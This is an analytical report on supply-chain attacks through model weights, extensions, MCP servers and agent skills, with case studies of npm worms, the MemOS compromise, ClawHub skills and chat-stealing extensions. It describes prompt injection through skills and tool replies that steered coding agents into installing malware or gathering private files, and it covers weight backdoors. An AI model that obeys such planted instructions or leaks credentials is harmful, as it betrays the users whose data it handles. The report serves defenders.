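# Software supply-chain attacks through model weights, browser extensions and AI agent tools

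## How supply-chain attacks work and what carries them

A software supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a product, component or update that they trust. The attacker corrupts something that many people will install themselves, instead of breaking into each computer separately. The corrupted item used to be an ordinary program or the code that went into one. It can now also be an AI model from a public download site, a browser extension, or a folder of instructions for an AI agent (an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or sending messages). The carrier is whatever brings the attack in, and the payload is the harmful part, such as code that steals passwords.

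Official definitions of a software supply-chain attack differ in breadth. *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it narrowly as an attacker getting into a software vendor's network and corrupting the software before the vendor sends it to customers. *Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, includes any malign compromise of software at any stage of its life. The broader definition is more useful because many of the newer attacks involve no break-in at any vendor. Instead, an attacker uploads a malicious item to a registry, a public site from which people download packages, models, extensions or skills. CISA's definition would exclude these attacks, although the same document lists lookalike code libraries among the common techniques.

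### The ways in

*Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) describes 107 distinct attack techniques, based on a review of 183 scientific works along with blogs and incident reports. It arranges them as an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the root and the alternative ways of reaching it as branches.

The largest branch covers the takeover of a legitimate project, which can be attacked in many places. An attacker can steal a maintainer's password and publish under the maintainer's name, or break into the build system, which turns source code into the file users download, and insert the payload there. In both cases, victims download the item they intended to get from its usual source.

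Publishing a lookalike takes far less effort, because the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the real project. CISA cites twelve malicious Python libraries that researchers found in 2018, with names such as "dajngo" to catch people looking for "django", a popular library for building websites. The fakes worked like the real library but also gave attackers a way into the victim's computer.

The remaining route is to acquire a trusted item and then alter it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that this happened to QuickLens, a Chrome extension with about 7,000 users. Its developer listed it for sale on 11 October 2025, two days after publishing it. It had a new owner by 1 February 2026, and a malicious update released on 17 February left the original function working. This case fits the attack tree poorly because Ladisa and colleagues assume an attacker who starts as an outsider with no privileges.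 A buyer starts with full control, so two-factor login and other protections against account theft don't prevent this attack.

Attackers also combine the routes. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026) describes people who cloned existing AI skills and later added credential-stealing code to the clones.

### Two cases from the installer era

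In August 2017 the official download servers for CCleaner, a tune-up tool for Windows PCs, began distributing a version that contained a malicious payload. Cisco Talos (2017), a security research group, reported in a technical analysis that users could download this version from 15 August to 12 September. Avast, which owned CCleaner, estimated that 2.27 million users had the malicious version, according to The Register's *Downloaded CCleaner lately?* (2017).

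The installer carried a valid digital signature, a cryptographic mark that computers use to confirm who released a file. Talos inferred from the signature and a leftover trace of the developer's build folder that an outsider had probably got into the development or build environment, though it could not rule out an insider. An Avast spokesperson gave Bing (2017), a reporter at CyberScoop, much the same explanation. A signature is a simple form of provenance, a verifiable record of who made an item and from what source, and here a malicious file had a genuine one. The payload depended on people running the tool with administrator rights and quit otherwise. When Talos published its findings, one of 64 antivirus engines flagged the file.

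The SolarWinds attack was slower and far more selective. SolarWinds makes Orion, software that organisations use to manage their computer networks. According to SolarWinds, the intruders had access for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested whether they could insert code into an Orion release. Their program on the build system swapped source files just before compilation, according to a analysis by the security firm CrowdStrike described in Krebs on Security (2021). SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it out as a routine update. The intruders did not modify the source code repository, so reading the code there would not have revealed the attack. An earlier SolarWinds timeline shows that they began inserting the real payload on 20 February 2020 and removed it that June. The security firm FireEye discovered it in December.

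Up to 18,000 customers could have downloaded an affected version, and news reports often gave that figure as the number of victims. SolarWinds estimates from sampled network records that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 customers. The company had reasons to prefer a small figure, but it also notes that US government estimates are consistent with it. The number of downloads can evidently be more than 100 times the number of victims, so millions of reported downloads of malicious skills may mean far fewer victims.

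According to CISA, third-party software leaves organisations badly exposed because much of it needs privileged access and it stays in frequent contact with its vendor for updates. The agency also judged in 2021 that supply-chain attacks typically demand strong technical skill and long commitment, except for simpler kinds such as tampering with open-source code or attacks through app stores. Uploading a malicious skill or extension is much closer to these simpler attacks than to SolarWinds.

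### From installers to agent tools

An installer puts a finished program on a computer, and an update replaces it with a newer version. A package is reusable code that developers build into their own programs. Package managers, the tools that download packages, also download whatever those packages depend on, which can include hundreds of other packages that no one receiving them chose individually.

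A model file holds weights, the numbers set during training that determine how an AI model behaves. Pickle, a Python format long common for weights, can run code when someone opens the file. Safetensors, another format, stores only numbers and descriptive data, so opening the file runs no code.

Browser extensions are small programs that run inside a browser. When one requests the broadest kind of access, Chrome warns users that it can "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit". Chrome checks for new versions at startup and every few hours, and installs them once the extension is idle, as Google's *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle* explains. Companies can pin an extension to one version, but by default everyone else receives whatever the publisher releases. According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, if an update requests new permissions that trigger a warning,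 the extension is disabled until the user agrees. But someone who buys an extension that already has broad access may never need to request more.

Unlike browser extensions, code editor extensions generally run outside the browser, with the developer's own permissions on the computer. In October 2026, a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor (*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, 2026). Arghire (2026) reports in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* that the extension gathered information about the host computer and tried to open a connection that would give an outsider access.

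Agent tools are the newest group. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. The agent first reads a short description when a session starts, then reads the full instructions when a user's request matches that description, and runs the scripts when the instructions call for them (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026, *MalSkillBench*). Installing a skill typically gives it the user's full local privileges with little scrutiny (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Do Not Mention This to the User*).

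An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. Many MCP servers are packages that users run on their own computers, and these have much the same access as a skill. Liu and colleagues distinguish MCP servers from skills because a server's code runs on a separately administered machine, but that is true only of remote servers. A plugin bundles several such additions for one agent. A memory library is a code package that lets an agent store notes and retrieve them in later sessions.

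| Carrier | When the untrusted content runs | With what permissions | How it updates | What a reviewer can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installer or update | At installation, then at each launch | Often administrator rights | Vendor's update channel, or a manual download | Usually compiled code and a signature |
| Code package | At installation or when a program uses it | Those of the developer, build machine or finished program | Package manager fetches new versions unless the developer pins one | Often source code, which may differ from the published file |
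| Model file, pickle | When a program opens it | Those of the program that opens it | A new download, sometimes automatic | The embedded code, with special tools; the weights only as numbers |
| Model file, safetensors | No code runs on opening; the weights act when the model works | Whatever the surrounding application lets the model do | A new download, sometimes automatic | Numbers and descriptive data |
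| Browser extension | While the browser runs, on events and on visited pages | Those the user granted, up to all data on all sites | Automatically, within hours | The packaged code, but not code fetched later |
| Code-editor extension | When the editor loads it | Usually the developer's own | Usually automatically | The packaged code, but not code fetched later |
| Skill | Instructions when a request matches; scripts when the agent runs them | Usually the user's own | Varies; a copied folder stays as it is until somebody replaces it | Plain instructions and scripts, but not what they link to |
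| MCP server | When it starts (if local) and at each tool call; the agent reads tool descriptions on connecting | Local: the user's own. Remote: whatever data and tokens the user supplies | Local: like a package. Remote: the operator can change it at any time | Local: the code. Remote: only the tool descriptions and replies |
| Plugin | As for the parts it contains | As for its parts, usually the user's own | Through a marketplace, which may pin a reviewed version | Its text and code |
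| Memory library | When the agent saves or looks up a note | Those of the agent's program | Like a package | The code; the stored notes only after they exist |

Pinning works only if the software enforces it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw in four major coding agents that researchers disclosed in September 2026. The agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that the code they received matched it.

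### One theft through every carrier

An access token is a string of characters that a program presents to an online service in place of a password. Suppose a settings file on a developer's laptop contains a token that allows changes to a company's code. Anyone who copies the token can act as the developer until the company cancels it.

A trojaned installer can steal the settings file most easily because it may run with administrator rights, which let it read the file whichever user owns it and send the contents to a server. A malicious package can do the same with the developer's ordinary rights, possibly during installation, before the developer has used the package. If the package is installed on a build machine, the tokens there may give access to more systems than those on the developer's laptop. A malicious pickle model file leads to the same theft when a researcher opens it to try the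 model.

Browser extensions normally cannot read files on the disk, but they can read what passes through the browser, including the token if a developer pastes it into a web page. The Hacker News reports that the attack using ShotBird, an extension from the same original developer as QuickLens, captured whatever victims typed into forms, including tokens and card details. A code-editor extension doesn't need the developer to paste the token, because it can open the settings file directly.

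A skill's bundled script can read the file, just as a package would. Its written instructions can instead tell the agent to include the file's contents in a request that looks like part of the task, so that the agent sends them out with its own legitimate tools. A local MCP server can read the file as a package can. A remote one has no access to the disk, but users often give such servers a token so that they can work with an online service, and a dishonest operator can keep it. A plugin can use any of these methods. A memory library can also steal the file as a package can, and it can take tokens that agents sometimes save in their notes. A planted note could also steer the agent in a later session, long after the user has forgotten where the note came from.

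A safetensors file cannot read anything itself. It can still lead to the theft of tokens if it holds the weights of a model that drives an agent, and someone trained that model to send tokens out under a particular condition. The theft would then look like any other action of the agent.

### What the payload is made of

Most of those thefts rely on ordinary code, which the computer executes whether or not anyone finds it persuasive. An analyst can in principle read the code, or run it in isolation and watch what it does.

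Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's, so unlike malicious code, it works only if the model complies. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* describes a case from October 2026 in which a text file in a Downloads folder, with no program attached, was written to get OpenAI's coding agent Codex to install a malicious package. Guo and colleagues generated malicious skills, loaded each one into a coding agent in an isolated test environment, and checked whether the harmful behaviour took place. It did for 94.5% of the skills with malicious code and 75.8% of those with malicious instructions. Some of that gap may come from their generator rather than from the agents, and the lower rate is still high enough to be a concern.

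Guo and colleagues also tested mixed skills, which split an attack between text and script so that neither half needs to look fully malicious by itself. Two reviewers, one checking only the code and the other only the text, could both pass such a skill.

Behaviour stored in a model's weights cannot be read the way code or text can. A model backdoor is hidden behaviour trained into the weights that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger, such as a phrase or a date. The safetensors file format does not protect against backdoors, because they are in the weights the file is meant to store. The damage depends on what people connect the model to. A backdoored model that only writes text for a careful reader can do little, while one that runs commands on a developer's laptop can do roughly what the developer can.

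### The claims, and the case for old malware in new packaging

Discussion of these carriers tends to run together three claims that need separate evidence.

One claim is that the attack surface is shifting from installers and packages to models, extensions and agent tools. It would be supported if models, extensions and agent tools accounted for a rising share of confirmed attacks and of actual victims. A growing number of malicious skills would not be enough, because attacks through packages may be growing just as fast, and the attack surface would then have expanded rather than shifted. The number may also reflect the work of very few people, since Liu and colleagues attribute 54.1% of the malicious skills they confirmed to a single actor.

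Speed is harder to compare because it can refer to the attacker's preparation time, the time from publication to the first theft, or the exposure window. The SolarWinds attack took more than a year to prepare. CCleaner's exposure window lasted four weeks, compared with about 11 hours for the tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace, but a short window may only mean that defenders reacted quickly. To support the claim that newer carriers make attacks faster, evidence would have to show that attackers reach many victims sooner after publication than they do through installers and packages. The claim fails if automatic updates and quick theft are equally common among those older carriers.

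Testing the claim that the new attacks are harder to detect requires a comparison with older ones, whose detection rates could also be low. Only one antivirus engine in 64 detected the compromised version of CCleaner. Lower recall (the share of malicious items that a detector catches) on the new carriers, at a similar false-positive rate (the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags), would support the claim, as would longer delays before discovery. Good results from ordinary scanners would weaken it. Precision (the share of flagged items that are malicious) also matters, because a reviewer who gets thousands of false alarms will stop reading them.

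A sceptic could argue, with good reason, that these attacks are just old malware in new packaging. Guo and colleagues write that "what changes is the carrier". They found a calculator skill whose malicious code matched that of an earlier Python package apart from the address it contacted. Of the 703 malicious skills they collected from public sites, 86.3% named a trustworthy-looking prerequisite for the agent to install, the same trick that fake-update emails use. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported skills for the agent OpenClaw that delivered infostealers, programs that collect passwords and similar data, to Apple computers. App stores are not a new worry either. The Atlantic Council's *Breaking trust*, which CISA was already citing in 2021, covers them alongside hijacked updates and open-source code.

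The sceptic's view that only the packaging has changed is largely right about the thefts themselves so far, but weaker on how attackers carry them out. Of the fifteen harmful behaviours that Guo and colleagues catalogue, nine work through either code or instructions, but six, such as replacing an agent's role or quietly redirecting its task, work only through instructions to a model. Familiar malware can also become harder to stop when it arrives with broader permissions or in a form that existing scanners do not examine. If the sceptic is right, scanners built for packages should need only modest changes to catch malicious skills and extensions. Backdoors in model weights fit the sceptic's view least because they contain no familiar malware to recognise, though this matters in practice only if attackers use them.

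## Case reports from code packages and agent tools

The best-documented supply-chain attacks still use ordinary code packages, and the largest of these attacks are worms. A worm is malware that copies itself from one victim to the next without further help from the attacker. Packages suit worms because many people who download them also publish their own, and often keep their publishing tokens on the same computer.

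### Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop

The Shai-Hulud worm spread in September 2025 on npm, the main JavaScript package registry. Days earlier, attackers had fooled an npm maintainer with an email that posed as npm's support team, according to a report by the security firm Socket that k-reel reposted. A second wave of the worm followed in November. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, lists two more campaigns in April 2026, two waves in May, and a June attack on at least 32 packages published under a Red Hat name. Unit 42 attributes the May waves to a group called TeamPCP. Shai-Hulud is now a family of worms, probably with several owners, and copycats have made it harder to tell who is behind each attack.

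The best documented member of the family is ChainDrop. On 4 August 2026 attackers took over the GitHub account of the developer who maintains keyv, a library that programs use to store and look up data. (GitHub is the site where most open-source projects keep their source code.) According to Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack*, the attackers first infected keyv and eight related packages. The worm then spread through a repeating cycle of installation, theft and republication.

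An npm package can name a script that runs before the package installs. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026), the infected packages used this script to fetch Bun, a legitimate program for running JavaScript, which then ran the main payload. The victim did not have to open the package or use it in a program. As Trent points out in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (2026), the installation also finishes normally, so most developers notice nothing.

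The payload then used more than 300 patterns to search the computer for credentials, including npm and GitHub tokens, keys to cloud services, and credentials for AI tools such as Claude, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. It encrypted what it found so that only the attackers could read it. It got the address to send the data to from a program stored on the Ethereum blockchain, which let the attackers move to a new server without changing the payload. If the lookup and a backup method both failed, the payload posted the encrypted data in a public GitHub repository under the victim's account.

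To republish packages, the worm needed an npm token that could publish without a second login step. Such tokens are useful for automated releases, where nobody is present to type a code. When the worm found one, it listed every package the token's owner could publish, downloaded the latest version of each, added itself, raised the version number slightly and published the result. Installing any of these new versions started the process again.

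Some of the copies were careless. OSV's *MAL-2026-11658* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious software, describes an infected package that contained none of the library it advertised. A developer would soon have noticed that the package didn't work, but only after the payload had run.

The worm could also spread without npm. If it stole a suitable GitHub token, it added files to as many as 50 branches of every repository that the token could access. A developer who later opened one of those repositories in the code editor VS Code, or started a session there with the coding agent Claude Code, could run the payload without installing any package. The worm listed "claude" as the author of some of its changes, presumably to pass them off as a coding agent's work. It also left a message warning that blocking the stolen token would crash live servers, which Elastic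 interprets as an attempt to scare developers out of doing so.

Elastic discovered the ChainDrop campaign through an automatic monitor that it runs to spot malicious npm releases. The monitor did not need to know about the worm in advance. However, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, of the security firm Semgrep, considered the worm's methods nothing new after Shai-Hulud.

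The attackers put their files into keyv's own source code, and the project's normal release system published them, so the first infected versions carried valid signed provenance. OSV's *MAL-2026-11558* (2026) documents this for one of the related packages. Endor Labs (2026), another security firm, found that the later infections typically came through stolen npm tokens and lacked provenance. Rejecting releases without provenance could have stopped many of those later versions, but it would have let through the first ones, which belonged to by far the most popular packages. In 2017, CCleaner's users similarly received a compromised installer with a genuine signature.

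### How many packages did ChainDrop infect?

Reported figures for ChainDrop's size range from about 400 to more than 1,300, mainly because some are counts of packages and others are counts of versions. A package can have many versions, and the worm published new ones for each package it reached.

By 4 August Endor Labs had verified 384 packages and 1,136 malicious versions, which it described as minimum figures. Elastic counted over 400 packages, and Muncaster reported more than 430 the next day. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) gives a figure of 1,300 package versions. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* uses the same number for packages, which is almost certainly a mistake. The security company Integrity360 gives the highest figures, 2,251 versions of 452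 packages.

The best estimate is around 450 packages. Versions per package rose from about three in Endor's count to about five in Integrity360's, which suggests that the worm infected many of the same packages repeatedly. A headline based on versions would make the worm seem to have spread to new projects much faster than it did.

Several reports also mention two billion monthly downloads. This is the usual combined traffic of all the affected packages, and most of it comes from the few popular ones that the attackers infected first. It does not measure how many people downloaded a malicious version or how many lost a token.

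The names of affected companies are better evidence of actual theft. Muncaster lists infected packages associated with Deliveroo, Ornikar, OneReach, Picsart and Qlik. The worm needed somebody's credentials to publish those packages, so it had very likely stolen a token from a person or system with access to each one.

ChainDrop returned in October 2026, when attackers compromised a package that developers use to connect their programs to a service called Tensorlake (Socket, *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack*, 2026). *ChainDrop supply chain attack injects credential-stealing worm into Tensorlake SDK* (Daws, 2026) reports that the payload again ran from a script before installation. In August, Elastic had advised developers to move to version 12 of npm, which blocks such scripts by default. The attackers evidently still expected to find enough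 people who used older versions or had switched the scripts back on.

### MemOS, a payload that waited for the agent

MemOS is an open-source memory library for AI agents. On 23 September 2026 attackers published malicious versions of two packages from its developer, MemTensor. One was an npm plugin that connects MemOS to the agent OpenClaw. The other, MemoryOS, was on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages.

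The attacker got in through MemTensor's own release process. According to the security firm SafeDep's analysis, reported in The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), the attacker made changes that caused the automated release system to leak its publishing tokens. 林 (2026), in *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵*, traces the malicious code to a maintainer's GitHub account. How the attacker gained access to that account remains unconfirmed, according to Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*.

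The payload, which researchers call sckit, ran only after installation. In the npm plugin, it ran when the agent's gateway started and each time the agent recalled a memory. In the Python package, it ran when a program imported the library.

It then looked for 13 kinds of credential, including tokens for npm, PyPI and GitHub, keys to Amazon's cloud, and tokens for Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. During a memory recall, the plugin also passed the user's current prompt to the payload. Prompts can contain sensitive information, such as a customer's complaint or a draft contract, so a stolen prompt may do damage even if it contains no credentials.

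Aikido discovered the campaign, according to Antipov. Zanki (2026) published an analysis for Socket the same day, titled *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*. SafeDep and the security firm StepSecurity also examined the campaign.

Many defences against malicious packages concentrate on installation, which is when ChainDrop ran. Developers can tell npm to ignore install scripts, and scanners can look closely at any package that has one. Antipov notes that ignoring install scripts did not block the MemOS payload, and that a scanner that checked only those scripts could miss it. Installing the plugin on an isolated test machine and watching for trouble would not have revealed the payload either, unless the tester also started OpenClaw and perhaps asked it something that made it recall a memory.

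Delaying the payload defeats one kind of check, but it does not make the attack hard to detect in general, because the file can still be read before it runs. The npm plugin kept an executable program in a hidden folder, which is unusual for a memory tool, and four security firms had described the attack by the end of the first day.

This trick predates its use against agents. In June 2026 StepSecurity reported on ensmallen, a Python package for machine learning on graphs, and several biology packages whose payload also ran on import. Malicious code in any library can run when a program uses that library. If more developers block install scripts, attackers will have a reason to move their payloads into the library's ordinary code, whether or not the library is related to AI.

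Malicious code is more valuable to an attacker when it runs inside an agent. StepSecurity, quoted by The Hacker News, explains that the plugin runs inside a process that handles user input and may inherit valuable credentials. An agent handles prompts all day, while a build machine might install a package without ever processing one.

sckit contained code for republishing itself on both npm and PyPI, and reports often call it a worm, but Antipov writes that Aikido found no evidence that it had spread beyond the two MemTensor packages. Clean npm versions appeared between the malicious ones. 林 suggests that the attacker was testing the payload, though a maintainer releasing ordinary updates could have left the same pattern.

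### False prerequisites on ClawHub

In late January 2026, attackers signed up as developers on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw skills, and uploaded malicious skills that posed as cryptocurrency bots and productivity tools, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old publish skills, so the attackers didn't have to compromise an existing project.

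Most of these skills relied on malware presented as a program that the agent had to install first. The security company Trend Micro describes how the agent passed this requirement on to the user as a normal setup step. A dialogue box then prompted the user for their password, and entering it helped the infection proceed.

The malware was usually Atomic Stealer, an infostealer for Apple computers. Trend Micro notes that criminals previously spread it through pirated software, which gave victims some reason to be suspicious. On OpenClaw, the request came from an assistant the victim had chosen and was already using. The attack did not require a security flaw in the agent. Unit 42 explains that OpenClaw does not isolate skills from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged into.

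The version Trend Micro examined took password stores from Apple's keychain and the password manager KeePass, along with various documents. It did not take the settings files in which developers often keep access tokens, and it did not try to stay on the computer after a restart. This looks like theft from ordinary users, whereas ChainDrop and sckit targeted people who publish software. It also means these skills had no obvious way to spread from one victim to the next.

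According to SC Media, Koi Security, a firm that checks software for risks, found the campaign when its researcher Oren Yomtov audited the marketplace with his OpenClaw assistant, Alex, and Koi wrote up the results from Alex's point of view. Yomtov and Alex examined all 2,857 skills then available and identified 341 as malicious. Of these, 335 used false prerequisites to install Atomic Stealer, according to The Hacker News (2026), and Koi named that group ClawHavoc.

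Antiy, a Chinese security company, counted many more malicious skills than Koi did. VPNCentral reports that by 5 February researchers had linked 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677 of them. Both counts could be correct. Koi counted the skills on the marketplace at the time of its audit, while Antiy counted skills by account a few days later, so its total may include skills that appeared after the audit or that ClawHub had already removed.

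A small number of attackers appear to be behind most of the malicious skills in both counts. Koi attributed 98% of the malicious skills it found to a single campaign, and one account was responsible for 57% of those Antiy found. Liu and colleagues found a similar concentration in their collection, so even a thousand malicious skills are weak evidence that attackers in general have started using them.

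In response, OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report skills, according to Secure Blink, and ClawHub later began to scan them. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026.

### postmark-mcp, an email tool with one added line

Postmark, an email-sending service for companies, has an official MCP server that lets an agent send emails. In September 2025 an outsider copied that server's code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. Koi Security found that the first fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address outside Postmark.

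This payload added a recipient to the emails the tool was meant to send. It barely resembles the malware in the other cases, because it did not search the disk or download anything. The line was ordinary code in the server, so it ran however the model assessed the email, and the agent did not have to obey a hidden instruction. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* lists password-reset links, invoices and internal messages among the emails at risk.

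Koi's automatic risk checker flagged the new version. Comparing the npm package with Postmark's official code would also have revealed the line, but only someone who knew the package was a copy would have had reason to do so. In ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, Koi's co-founder Idan Dardikman said that companies do not list MCP servers in their software inventories or assess them as they would other suppliers. That may be true of many companies, but Koi has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells a remedy.

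Koi's account of how much people trusted the package deserves more doubt. Koi describes a tool that developers recommended to each other and used every day, and Dardikman spoke of assistants copying emails to outsiders "for months". But Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the package's first publication to 15 September 2025, two days before the malicious version. If that date is correct, the attacker released all fifteen harmless versions within about two days, which would have made the package look established but given people little time to depend on it.

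The download figures fit the shorter history. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reports 1,500 downloads a week, while ThaiCERT reports 1,643 in total before npm removed the package. These figures agree if the package was available for little more than a week. Some downloads could have come from automated systems that copy or scan everything on npm, so the number of people whose emails leaked may be far smaller than the download count.

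### Malware that uses the victim's coding assistant

Malware that gets a coding assistant to do its searching needs very little code of its own, and the search may look like part of the developer's work.

In July 2026, the npm package memtry-cli installed an MCP server with a tool that appeared to help the user get started, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-10736* (2026). When the assistant used the tool, the reply contained a prompt to search the user's home directory, including the folders of Claude, Gemini and Cursor, for chat histories, CVs, financial material and applications to the start-up investor Y Combinator. OSV credits the finding to Amazon Inspector, a security scanning service.

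Most of the packages described above targeted tokens, which an attacker can use immediately, while memtry-cli targeted personal information. An intrusive but honest product for building a personal memory might have an agent collect some of the same files. OSV classes the package as malicious, and few users would expect a setup tool to go through their job applications. Still, written instructions like these can be hard to judge because they contain no password-stealing code for an analyst to recognise.

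Other attacks leave instructions where an assistant will find them later. The software company Commit describes TrapDoor, a set of 34 malicious npm and PyPI packages that stole credentials and also planted files for coding assistants to read. The instructions can stay in the developer's project after the package is gone, so clean-up would have to remove both.

SANDWORM_MODE, another npm worm, went further into the assistant's setup. According to the Socket report that k-reel reposted, it spread through lookalike packages, three of which posed as Claude Code and one as OpenClaw. Victims may therefore have installed it while looking for an AI tool. *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер* (Antipov, 2026) describes a worm that steals developers' keys and uses a fake MCP server to infect Claude, Cursor and VS Code.

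These attacks depend on the AI model to very different degrees. ChainDrop used a Claude Code setting that runs a command when a session starts, so the model had no chance to refuse. memtry-cli needed the model to read a request and carry it out. Better model training might therefore protect users from memtry-cli, but it would not stop ChainDrop's command.

### What the reports leave out

Case reports describe attacks that somebody caught, so the attacks that are hardest to detect are the least likely to appear in them. This matters a great deal for judging whether newer attacks are harder to detect. Aikido's *A Shai-Hulud npm payload came back 111 days later* reports that somebody republished a known Shai-Hulud payload on npm after 111 days, and it got past the malware scanning. If scanners can miss a payload that researchers have already studied, a small number of reports about a newer carrier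 is poor evidence that the carrier is safe.

Most of the reports also come from companies that sell protection, and these companies probably choose examples in which their products work. Commit says that its product would have blocked all 34 TrapDoor packages on first installation because they had no track record. Checking for a track record would have been much less useful against keyv, which had a long history and hundreds of millions of downloads. Several of the TrapDoor packages had between 0 and 42 downloads a week, so even a confirmed attack may have had almost no victims.

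Government warnings are less independent than they look. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore refers readers to Socket for the full list of ChainDrop packages and cites pages by the security firms Wiz and SafeDep as its references. This isn't improper, since those firms had examined the files, but an agency that repeats a vendor's figure doesn't provide a second count.

The technical details in these case reports are more trustworthy than the estimates of harm. Several firms can download the same malicious version and check what it does, as they did with MemOS, but people outside the affected organisations cannot easily check how many emails an attacker read or how many stolen tokens still worked. Firms also have an incentive to announce the first attack of its kind. The first malicious MCP server will get more attention than one more infected package, so the number of case reports for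 each type of carrier partly reflects what security firms find interesting.

With those limits in mind, the cases give little support to the claim that attackers are moving away from packages. On 11 May 2026, a single campaign poisoned 170 packages on npm and PyPI. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) lists among them a website-building component with over three million weekly downloads and the official packages for using models from the AI company Mistral. Datadog Security Labs' *Backdoored Cemu release linked to TanStack and Mistral supply chain campaign* (2026) connects the same campaign to an even older carrier, a tampered release of Cemu, a program for playing Wii U games on a PC.

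Many of the attacks on agent tools were also package attacks. The malicious versions of postmark-mcp, memtry-cli and the MemOS plugin all reached users through npm. A wave of infected PyPI packages in June 2026 included ray-mcp-server and tiktoken-mcp, according to VPNCentral's *New Shai-Hulud Wave Hits PyPI Packages Used by MCP and Bioinformatics Developers*. Of the main cases here, only ClawHub's skills came from a marketplace built for agents. Attackers have new things to steal and new ways to run a payload, but they still deliver it mostly through package registries that predate agents.

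## Case reports from browser and code-editor extensions

Browser extensions let attackers reach ordinary computer users, most of whom have never written a program. Attackers distribute the extensions through browser makers' stores, so they don't need a package registry. In several cases since 2025, they took people's conversations with AI chatbots.

### How an extension reads a conversation

Every extension includes a manifest, a file that lists the permissions it needs and the websites it will run on. As Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher (2025) explain in *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, an extension's content scripts run inside web pages, where they can read the text, change it and interact with forms. A separate background script can contact other servers. In a typical theft, the content script copies data from the page and passes it to the background script, which sends it to the attacker.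 Legitimate extensions also pass messages between these two parts, so a reviewer can't reject an extension for this design alone.

Encryption protects a chatbot conversation while it travels between the AI company's servers and the user's computer. The browser must decrypt the conversation to display it, and an extension's content script can then copy the text from the page. The attacker doesn't need the user's password or access to the AI company's systems. Unit 42 points out that the copying itself makes no network requests, so a company that monitors its network could notice only the later upload.

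Extensions can also use accounts the user is already logged into. In February 2026 Unit 42 reported an extension named Chrome MCP Server - AI Browser Control, whose publisher claimed that all data stayed in the browser. When a user clicked "Connect", the extension opened a persistent connection to a remote server. The server's operator could then take screenshots, fill in forms and run code in the open page. If that page was the user's bank, the operator could act as the user there. An AI browser-control tool is a good disguise for this attack because users expect to grant it sweeping permissions.

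### Two lookalike AI sidebars

On 29 December 2025 the security company OX Security reported two Chrome extensions to Google for stealing conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. According to its report, *900K Users Compromised*, one had more than 600,000 users and the other more than 300,000. Both imitated a real product from the company AITOPIA that adds a chat panel to the side of any web page, and both gave users a working panel.

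After installation, the extensions asked for permission to collect anonymous usage data. If the user agreed, they recorded the address of every page the user visited and copied both sides of any conversation displayed on ChatGPT's or DeepSeek's website. They uploaded this data every 30 minutes. AITOPIA, which the extensions imitated, also stores chats, but only those that users hold through its own panel, and it tells them so. When a user removed one of the extensions, a new tab opened offering the other.

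The larger extension still had a "Featured" badge when OX published its findings. The Chrome Web Store gives this badge to extensions it considers well made, and the badge moves them up in search results.

Microsoft later found activity from these extensions in more than 20,000 organisations that use its business services. This is better evidence of real use than the store's user counts, because it comes from Microsoft's monitoring of its customers' systems. However, an organisation counts even if only one employee had the extension, and Microsoft did not report how many conversations the attackers obtained. Microsoft also found that updates switched data collection back on for people who had turned it off.

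The 900,000 figure is best read as an upper limit on victims. It includes people who never used ChatGPT or DeepSeek in that browser, and it counts twice anyone who installed both extensions. G DATA's *Browser Spy-Ons* (2026) describes an extension named Smart Sidebar, with over 400,000 users, that uploaded ChatGPT conversations. Its store identifier and version number match those of the larger extension in OX's report, so it is the same extension under a different name. G DATA's analysis therefore confirms the theft without adding 400,000 victims to the total.

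### Urban VPN

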